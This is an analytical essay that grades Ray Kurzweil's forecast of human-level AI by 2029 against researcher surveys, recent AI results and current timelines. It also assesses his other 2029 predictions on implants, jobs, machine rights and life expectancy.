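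There doesn't seem to be a good poll of AI researchers from 1999. Kurzweil recalls a Stanford conference on his forecast where most of the experts agreed that human-level AI would come but thought it would take about a hundred years. The closest published figures come from a 2006 conference marking the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop that gave AI its name. Of 123 people who said when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, only 9 chose a date within 25 years (by 2031), 50 chose more than 50 years, and another 50 chose never.

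Later polls moved a long way towards Kurzweil's forecast, though not steadily. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed several groups of researchers in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave a 50 per cent chance that, by 2040, machines could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. In a larger 2016 survey of people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences, the 50 per cent date was 2061. That survey asked different people a harder question, about when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, so the later date doesn't mean that researchers had become more pessimistic.

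For that harder question, the date was 2060 in 2022 but fell to 2047 in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. A 13-year drop in one year suggests that most researchers hadn't anticipated language models. The answers also depended heavily on wording. Other respondents in the 2023 survey estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation, and their 50 per cent date was 2116. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation, so it's hard to see how both dates could be right. Even the earlier date, 2047, is 18 years after Kurzweil's.

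### What AI could do in late 2026

Mathematics provides some of the best evidence for the forecast. The Riemann hypothesis, which Armstrong and Sotala had chosen as their example of a problem that needs insight, was also one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of these problems by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis was proved with AI assistance a year later, in November 2026.

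OpenAI had also released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October, a central problem concerning which calculations are hard even to approximate. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis posted on Less Wrong in December, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

A sceptic can reply that mathematics suits machines unusually well, because a computer can check a proof and a model can try thousands of times. AI research is messier, and the evidence there is more mixed. In November 2026 the independent evaluator METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. Outsiders can't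 fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

OpenAI's report of the same month, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimates that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of the time at writing code that serves models to users. A doubling in seven months is very fast, but a human researcher would be expected to complete most tasks of this length.

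Consistency is another weakness of large language models. In November 2026, Google researchers led by Kelly published *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent when they had to be right every time across repeated attempts and slightly altered versions of a question. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. The inconsistency counts against Kurzweil's claim that computers would consistently perform at their best, though three years remain.

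Physical skill lags further behind. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid robot, and the best of them succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. In the discussion *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will fold laundry with a robot at roughly human speed and beat any video game on Steam, a large online shop. His predictions suggest that AI cannot yet do either.

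Another test is Kurzweil's 1999 list of things that computers couldn't yet do, which includes describing a crowded kitchen table, summarizing a film, tying a pair of shoelaces, telling a dog from a cat and recognizing humour. Chatbots now do all of these except tie shoelaces, and in 2024 Google DeepMind showed a two-armed laboratory robot doing that. The list seems a fair test because he chose it before anyone knew which items would be hard. It also shows that doing something once is much easier than doing it reliably, since almost nobody owns a robot that can tie shoelaces.

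The forecast looks likely to succeed if human-level AI means passing the Turing test, although either side could still win the bet with Kapor under its strict rules. If it means that nobody can name a human ability that machines lack, the forecast would clearly fail today, and succeeding by 2029 would require three years of rapid progress in robotics as well as software.

### What forecasters say now

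Current forecasts differ by more than twenty years, largely because they predict different things. Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, two of DeepMind's founders, both expect AGI soon but define it differently. The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts two milestones, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. The panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is the one that underestimated AI's progress on the Millennium Prize Problems.

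| Forecaster | What has to exist | When |
|---|---|---|
| Legg, November 2026 | "Minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks that people typically can | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | A system with the full range of human cognitive abilities | In two to three years |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI researchers so good that a company would choose them, working alone, over the best human team without AI | Likely in 2027 |
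| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour | Median of 2050, if before 2100 |

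If AI in 2029 could do everything a typical office worker does but did only mediocre legal work, Legg would be right about minimal AGI, but the AI would not yet meet the panel's definition of AGI. Whether Kurzweil was right would depend on which of his descriptions one used.

Hassabis sets a high bar too. He has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Nobody would ask this of a typical person, so the standard is the best human thinking, as it is on the flap of Kurzweil's 2005 book. Hassabis's forecast has also been fairly stable. In 2025 he expected AGI in three to five years, a range that includes 2029, according to *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of forecasts posted on Less Wrong.

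The panel's median date of 2050 assumes that most of the panel will agree, at some point before 2100, that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80 per cent chance. Combining the two answers gives roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050, so the date by which AGI is more likely than not is later. On the same assumption, the experts gave a 25 per cent chance of AGI before the end of 2039. That is about 20 per cent overall, and the chance by 2029 must be lower. Superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records on other questions, gave a median of 2047 on the same assumption.

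However, the Forecasting Research Institute collected these answers in April and May 2026, before the autumn's results in mathematics. One of them already looked dated when the survey closed. The experts expected that by the end of the year the best model would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 per cent reliability, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May METR put Anthropic's Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes. If the experts underestimated progress over the next eight months, they may well have underestimated it over the next twenty years too, although their forecasts about lawyers could still be right.

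The AI Futures Project raises the opposite worry, because its dates move a lot. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the volunteers who graded Kurzweil's 2019 predictions, moved his median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the project judged that the world was moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the pace in the scenario *AI 2027*. By November Lifland and colleagues thought the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

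METR's report was the main reason for the change. METR estimated that the pace of progress had doubled and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated from these figures that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7 (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of that happening by November. Their new forecasts, made by several methods that mostly extrapolated recent trends, gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028 for AI that could replace human AI researchers.

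The forecasters were right to update after such a large surprise, but their new dates depend heavily on an uncertain estimate of the speed-up. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a true value anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues also couldn't work out exactly why their model had been wrong, which makes it hard to know how far to trust the repaired version. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He points out that small changes in how quickly an exponential accelerates can move a date a long way, which was also true of Kurzweil's curve.

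*2025 in AI predictions* grades a set of predictions about 2025 and finds that most overestimated progress, which gives some reason for caution about very short forecasts. Elon Musk thought AI would probably be smarter than any single human that year. Another forecaster gave a 60 per cent chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025, which was about eleven months too early. The post acknowledges that people who make bold public predictions aren't a random sample.

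Some forecasts can't be graded. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* ended its 2026 predictions with "AGI 2027" and gave no definition. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, contrasts this with the report's forecast a year earlier that AI agents would handle more than 5 per cent of large retailers' online sales. That forecast failed, but readers learned that agents were shopping on a smaller scale than Benaich had expected. Readers will learn little from whether "AGI 2027" is judged right or wrong. Kurzweil's forecast falls between the two, since it has a date and several partial definitions.

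It seems more likely than not that AI will match a typical person at most cognitive work by the end of 2029, provided governments and companies don't slow development down. AI seems unlikely to match the best people at everything, including physical work, by then.

### Would a correct date vindicate the method?

Kurzweil arrived at 2029 by adding about ten years to his hardware date to allow for the software, much of which he expected to come from studying the brain. In *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), a published discussion, he said that few people still doubted the hardware, and that a "grand project" to reverse-engineer the brain, comparable to the Human Genome Project, would answer doubts about the software. Kurzweil (2000) describes a cruder alternative, in which engineers scan a particular person's brain and copy it into a computer without fully understanding how it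 works. His example is a copy of himself in 2035.

Efforts to scan and simulate the human brain haven't got very far. In 2024 scientists published a complete map of the connections in an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many. The European Union's Human Brain Project began in 2013 with the hope of simulating a human brain within ten years. It ended in 2023 without doing so, after spending about €600 million. Meanwhile, AI companies built language models such as GPT-4 without needing to scan a brain. They trained neural networks, whose basic idea comes from the brain, to predict text, using more and more computing power.

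Kurzweil's defenders can point out that he never claimed there was only one route to human-level AI. In the prologue of the 1999 book, he calls brain scanning "one approach" and describes another, in which engineers train massively parallel neural networks, combined with other methods, to understand language, and the computers then read all the world's books, magazines and scientific journals. This is a good description of how language models learn, about twenty years early. Even in his 2029 chapter, scientists have decoded fewer than half of the brain's specialized regions, so he did not expect human-level machines to require a complete account of the brain. In a talk a few years later, he expected general AI research and reverse engineering of the brain to produce human-level AI together.

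Defenders of the forecast can also argue that the date depended on computing, which turned out to matter enormously. In 1999 many AI researchers thought the missing ingredient was a better theory of intelligence. Kurzweil thought simple methods combined with a lot of computation would solve a surprisingly wide range of problems, and language models have largely proved him right.

Computing power has not become cheaper as fast as Kurzweil predicted. In early 2025, the $4,000 in his forecast bought between a twelfth and a third of the computing capacity he estimated for a human brain, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. If price-performance keeps doubling every 21 months, the same money will buy the full capacity between about 2028 and 2031. Adding the ten years he allowed for software would move his forecast of human-level AI to about 2038 to 2041. If it arrives in 2029 instead,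 his date will be right because two errors cancelled out, with the hardware arriving about ten years later than he predicted and the software needing about ten years less to catch up.

A defender could reasonably argue that $4,000 was the wrong budget, because the first human-level machine will surely run in an enormous data centre. Supercomputers reached Kurzweil's figure for the brain in 2012, only three years later than he predicted. But he didn't derive 2029 from supercomputers, and using them would make the gap between having the hardware and having the software 17 years instead of ten. If one can choose the budget afterwards, almost any date for human-level AI will fit the curve.

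The 2029 forecast could also prove right by luck. Suppose ten futurists each choose a year at random from a fifty-year period, and human-level AI arrives somewhere in the middle of it. The chance that at least one of them is within two years of the right date is about 65 per cent. Vinge, Moravec, Yudkowsky, Goertzel and others published dates, so somebody was likely to do well. Only about a quarter of the assessors' grades for Kurzweil's 2019 predictions were favourable, which makes it harder to believe that his method can identify the right year.

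Kurzweil was the best-known of these forecasters long before language models, so he wasn't picked out afterwards as the lucky one. He also kept the same date when it was unfashionable. His prediction was risky, since only about 7 per cent of those polled at the 2006 conference expected human-level AI by 2031. If his general outlook implied even odds by about 2030, and a typical attendee would have put the probability at 7 per cent, success would favour his outlook over theirs by about seven to one. That would be strong evidence that he was right about the importance of computing and the rough timescale. It would be much weaker evidence for his particular curve, because Moravec and Vinge shared most of the outlook and gave different dates.

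Legg has said that reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines* persuaded him, around 2001, that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades. He concluded that learning algorithms that could use them would become more and more valuable, and for many years he has given 2028 as his date for a 50 per cent chance of AGI. Because his reasoning drew on Kurzweil's book, his forecast isn't independent support for Kurzweil's. It does show that a reader could accept the argument about computing, leave out the brain scans, and arrive at nearly the same year. An inventor who followed Legg's version would have gone into machine learning rather than the "grand project" of mapping neurons.

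## What else was predicted for 2029, and how far along is it?

Besides human-level AI and cheap computing, Kurzweil's 2029 chapter covers how people will see and remember, what jobs they will have, who will count as a person and how long everyone will live. He expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of 1,000 human brains, which almost certainly won't happen by 2029. But several of these other predictions need only good software and are holding up fairly well without that much computing power.

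| Prediction for 2029, mostly in the chapter's words | Prospect with three years left |
|---|---|
| Machines create "significant new knowledge" with "little or no human intervention" | On course |
| There is "significant struggle over intellectual property rights" | On course |
| "Discussion of the legal rights of machines is growing" | On course |
| "Many of the leading artists are machines" | Possible |
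| Machines claim to be conscious, and "these claims are largely accepted" | Possible |
| Neural implants that enhance memory and reasoning are "becoming available" | Very unlikely |
| "Displays are now implanted in the eyes" | Very unlikely |
| Nanobots serve "to a limited extent as repair agents in the bloodstream" | Very unlikely |
| There is "almost no human employment in production, agriculture, and transportation" | Very unlikely |
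| Human life expectancy is "around 120 years" | Very unlikely |

### Discovery, art and consciousness

The prediction about new knowledge has already come true in mathematics, where AI has solved open problems with little human help. The chapter also says that computers have read all available literature. Reading all of it is much harder, because nobody has scanned many older books and publishers are fighting over the rest. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over roughly half a million books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Kurzweil seems to have been right to expect "ever increasing levels of litigation" over intellectual property.

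Machines make a lot of music but aren't yet leading artists. In November 2025 the streaming service Deezer estimated that AI had generated about a third of the tracks uploaded each day but only about 0.5 per cent of what people listened to. Quality probably isn't the main obstacle, since 97 per cent of people in a survey for Deezer couldn't tell AI music from human music. Xania Monet, an AI-generated R&B singer, reached a Billboard radio chart that autumn. But a human poet, Telisha Jones, writes her lyrics, whereas Kurzweil predicted that machine artists would no longer need to associate with humans.

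Kurzweil predicted that machines would claim to be conscious and that people would accept those claims. The first part came true almost as soon as the book was published. His 2001 essay mentions computer games that already claimed, in effect, to be conscious, though he finds them unconvincing. He argues that no objective test can settle whether a machine is conscious, but he expects people to accept the claims anyway because the machines will be intelligent and emotionally subtle enough to win them over. He calls this "a political prediction, not a philosophical argument".

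Whether chatbots claim to be conscious also depends on company policy, since developers generally train them to deny it or to call the question open. In a survey that Noemi Dreksler and colleagues published in 2025, the median American adult gave a 5 per cent chance that some AI already had subjective experiences, and a 30 per cent chance that one would by 2034. The median AI researcher gave chances of 1 and 25 per cent. Opinion could shift quickly if chatbots began to argue that they were conscious, but it would have to shift a long way for people to "largely" accept the claim by 2029.

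### Machines and the law

Kurzweil's prediction about legal rights for machines is cautious. He expects that in 2029 discussion of these rights will be growing but the law won't yet fully recognize them. This is about as safe a prediction as a growing neo-Luddite movement.

He was more specific in his 2005 book, which expected lawsuits to change the law before legislators did. His example was a mock motion that the lawyer Martine Rothblatt had filed in 2003 to stop a company from disconnecting a conscious computer. So far, legislators have acted first, with Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passing laws to prevent AI from becoming a legal person. In March 2025 a US appeals court also rejected the computer scientist Stephen Thaler's attempt to name his AI system as the author of a picture, ruling that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright.

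In a similar case in the chapter, Kurzweil's invented reader, Molly, holds a patent in 2029 on something her virtual assistant George invented, because George "needed a responsible agent". Kurzweil was right that a machine wouldn't be able to hold the patent. But American patent law requires the named inventor to have conceived the invention, and the patent office confirmed in November 2025 that only a human can conceive one. Molly's patent would probably be invalid under today's rules.

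### Implants, eyes and nanobots

Brain implants work, but only a few people with severe disabilities have the advanced ones. By early 2026 Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, had about twenty people in trials of a device that lets paralysed people control a computer by thinking about moving. The device has about a thousand electrodes for a brain of some 86 billion neurons, far short of the "perfected" high-bandwidth connection that Kurzweil predicted. Research on memory is at an earlier stage. In 2023 researchers at the University of Pennsylvania reported that well-timed electrical pulses had improved word recall by about a fifth, a gain for which few healthy people would have brain surgery. The eight participants had brain injuries and already had electrodes in their brains as part of their epilepsy treatment.

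The best evidence on displays in the eye comes from a trial of a retinal implant called PRIMA, published in October 2025. Surgeons put a chip two millimetres wide under the retinas of people who had lost their central vision to macular degeneration. A camera in a pair of glasses sends the chip an image in infrared light. Of the 32 people who completed a year, 26 could see meaningfully better, and many could read letters again. But the chip has only 378 pixels and shows no colour, whereas Kurzweil predicted high-resolution, three-dimensional images for people with normal sight.

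His nanobots are further away. He wrote that by 2029 microscopic robots would each have the computing capacity of a human brain. In December 2025 engineers at the universities of Pennsylvania and Michigan described what they called the smallest fully programmable autonomous robots, which can swim, sense temperature and follow very simple programs. Each measures 200 by 300 by 50 micrometres, too large to fit through a capillary, which is less than 10 micrometres wide. Researchers at ETH Zurich have used magnets to steer drug-carrying capsules through the blood vessels of pigs, and doctors could conceivably try them in a few patients by 2029. The capsules are large enough to see with the naked eye, though a generous grader might call them repair agents.

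In his 2005 book, Kurzweil predicted that by the early 2030s nanobots and other devices would have replaced the heart, lungs, stomach, liver and blood cells, leaving little more than the skeleton, skin, sense organs and brain. He has moved some of his dates. In 2001 he expected nanobots in the brain to provide full virtual reality by 2030. In an October 2025 lecture covered in MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress*, he said robots would connect the brain to the cloud in "the 2030s".

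### Farms, factories and lorries

About 900 million people work in agriculture, roughly a quarter of the world's workers. American manufacturers employed about 12.7 million people in 2025, down from 17.3 million in 1999, so Kurzweil was right about the direction in that case. But for his prediction of "almost no human employment" by 2029 to come true, nearly all of these jobs and those of the world's drivers would have to disappear in three years.

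Even perfect software couldn't do this in time, because people replace their vehicles slowly. The United States has about 289 million cars and light trucks, with an average age of nearly 13 years, and dealers sell about 16 million new ones a year. If every vehicle sold starting tomorrow drove itself, about five-sixths of the vehicles on the road at the end of 2029 would still need a driver.

Kurzweil also predicted that there would be "many more lawyers than doctors" in 2029. The United States already had more lawyers than doctors in 1999, about a million compared with 800,000.

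### Life expectancy

The lifespan forecasts are the easiest to check because governments publish life expectancy figures every year. Kurzweil predicted an expected life span of over 100 in 2019 and around 120 in 2029.

| Life expectancy at birth | 1999 | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 66 | 73 | 73 |
| United States | 76.7 | 78.8 | 79.0 |
| Women in Japan | 84.0 | 87.5 | 87.1 |

US life expectancy rose by 2.3 years between 1999 and 2024. To reach the predicted 120 by 2029, it would have to rise by another 41 years in five years. Only one person, Jeanne Calment of France, is reliably known to have lived to 120.

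Official life expectancy figures assume that today's death rates will never change, so they understate how long a baby will live if medicine keeps improving. Kurzweil could therefore argue that he meant children born in 2019 would eventually live past 100. The passage doesn't support this reading, because it compares the new figure with the historical rise from less than forty, which is a rise in the official measure. Even on this reading, the prediction may well be wrong. In 2024 the demographer S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues studied the longest-lived populations and found that gains in life expectancy had slowed since 1990. They concluded that, unless scientists find a way to slow ageing itself, no more than about 15 per cent of women and 5 per cent of men were likely to reach 100.

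### How the 2001 essay rounded the trend up

In a 2001 essay, Kurzweil predicted that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. He put the gain at the time at almost half a year per year, but the true figure was about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. Luu also objects to using the world figure, because much of that gain came from countries catching up as they reduced early deaths, which can't raise life expectancy beyond that of the healthiest populations. In longer-lived American groups, the gain was only about 0.1 years per year.

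Kurzweil doesn't explain how he arrived at ten years, but it fits his estimate, in the same essay, that the rate of progress doubles every decade. Half a year doubled once is a year. With the same doubling and a more accurate starting point, the date changes a great deal:

| Gain per year in 2001 | Doublings needed to reach one year | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 years | 1 | 2011 |
| 0.3 years | 1.7 | 2018 |
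| 0.2 years | 2.3 | 2024 |
| 0.1 years | 3.3 | 2034 |

Rounding 0.2 up to 0.5 therefore brings the date forward by 13 years. The assumption of doubling is even weaker. In 2002 the demographers Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel showed that life expectancy for women in the world's longest-lived country had risen almost linearly since 1840, by about three months a year, with no sign of the exponential growth that Kurzweil's date needed.

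### A date that keeps moving

Kurzweil now calls the point at which people gain a year for every year they live "longevity escape velocity".

| When he gave the date | Date | Years ahead | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | By 2011 | 10 | Everyone |
| 2016 | Around 2029 | 13 | Everyone |
| March 2024 | 2029 | 5 | Diligent people |
| 2024 book | Around 2030 | 6 | "The most diligent and informed people" |
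| October 2025 | Roughly 2032 | 7 | Diligent people first |
| June 2026, as reported | Around 2032 | 6 | Diligent people first |

The 2016 date comes from an interview excerpted in Fight Aging!'s *The Playboy Interview with Ray Kurzweil* (2017), and the first of the 2024 dates comes from a talk quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025). Fortune printed the passage from Kurzweil's 2024 book. In *Legendary futurist predicts the 'end of ageing'*, Hopewell (2026) introduces the latest forecast as "within about a decade" but gives the date as 2032, about six years away.

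Luu's complaint that Kurzweil pushes this date back by more than a year per year is no longer accurate. The date moved 18 years between 2001 and 2016, but only about three in the decade since. The forecast is now close enough to test, but Kurzweil has made it harder to test. In 2001 he predicted the gain for everyone, so statisticians could have measured it. He now predicts it only for diligent people, so if national figures show no gain in 2032, he can say that most people weren't diligent enough.

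Kurzweil also changed what he was measuring. His 2001 essay compares gains in longevity since the eighteenth century, which suggests he meant life expectancy at birth. In 2016 he explained that he meant a person's remaining life expectancy. Luu applies this explanation to the 2001 forecast, although Kurzweil gave it 15 years later and about a different date.

The two measures lead to different targets. Suppose someone has a remaining life expectancy of e years and a chance m of dying in the next year, and medical progress adds g years a year to the life expectancy of people their age. If they survive the year, their remaining life expectancy changes by roughly

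m × e − 1 + g

For an American aged 65, e is 19.7 and m is about 0.014. Without any progress, their remaining life expectancy falls by about 0.72 years, or nearly nine months, over the next year. It doesn't fall by a full twelve months because e already took into account the risk of dying that year, which survivors have avoided. At that age, e was 17.6 in 2000, so progress has recently added about one month a year. Progress would have to be about eight times as fast for remaining life expectancy to stop falling, and eleven times as fast to add a full year every year, as Kurzweil expects.

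In 2009, according to *Machines of Loving Grace*, Kurzweil predicted that technology would be able to return him to a biological age of forty by 2024. He turned 76 that year, and the book says the prediction doesn't seem to have come true.

Other optimists give later dates. Hopewell reports that Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns for research on ageing, sees about a 50% chance of reaching escape velocity by the mid-to-late 2030s, and that the geneticist George Church has suggested 2050.

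### Why a clinical trial is slower than a software update

A drug company can't release a product within days and fix it later, as a software developer can, because a bad drug can kill people before anyone notices the mistake. A 2021 industry study of the previous decade's drugs found that only about 8 per cent of those that started human trials were approved. Successful drugs took an average of 10.5 years from the first human trial to American approval, with 2.3, 3.6 and 3.3 years for the three phases of trials and 1.3 years for regulatory review. At that average pace, a successful drug that enters its first trial this month will reach patients in mid-2037, five years after Kurzweil's latest date.

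Part of this delay is institutional and could shrink. In 2020 Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, and American regulators authorized it eleven months later. Governments paid for factories in advance, and regulators reviewed data as they arrived. The trial was also quick because so many people were catching the disease that the vaccine's effect showed within months.

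Drugs against ageing are among the hardest to test quickly. Suppose a drug cuts the death rate by a fifth, which would be an enormous success, and researchers give it to 1,500 people aged 65 and a placebo to another 1,500. After a year they would expect about 17 deaths with the drug and 21 without, a difference that could easily be chance. Even after six years they would expect roughly 98 and 122, which is still not conclusive. Researchers planning a trial of the diabetes drug metformin against ageing chose about this size and length, and planned to count heart attacks, cancers and dementia as well as deaths. They first proposed the trial around 2015, and ten years later they still hadn't raised enough money to start. Metformin is an old, cheap drug that no company can patent for this purpose, so nobody has much commercial reason to pay for the trial.

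At MIT, Kurzweil forecast that simulated "digital trials" would replace human ones, and Hopewell quotes his view that simulators can produce safety data "in hours rather than the years that clinical trials typically require". The US Food and Drug Administration took a small step in this direction in April 2025, when it announced a plan to phase out animal testing for some drugs and replace it partly with computer models, though it still requires trials in people.

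Simulation could save a lot of time by rejecting bad drugs early, and AI may find much better candidates. But a regulator can't trust a simulator's forecast of a drug's effects over ten years until someone has compared such forecasts with what happened to real patients. Researchers can use old trials for this when the new drug resembles an old one. If a treatment slows ageing in a new way, there are no earlier results to check against, so researchers will have to wait to see how the first patients age.
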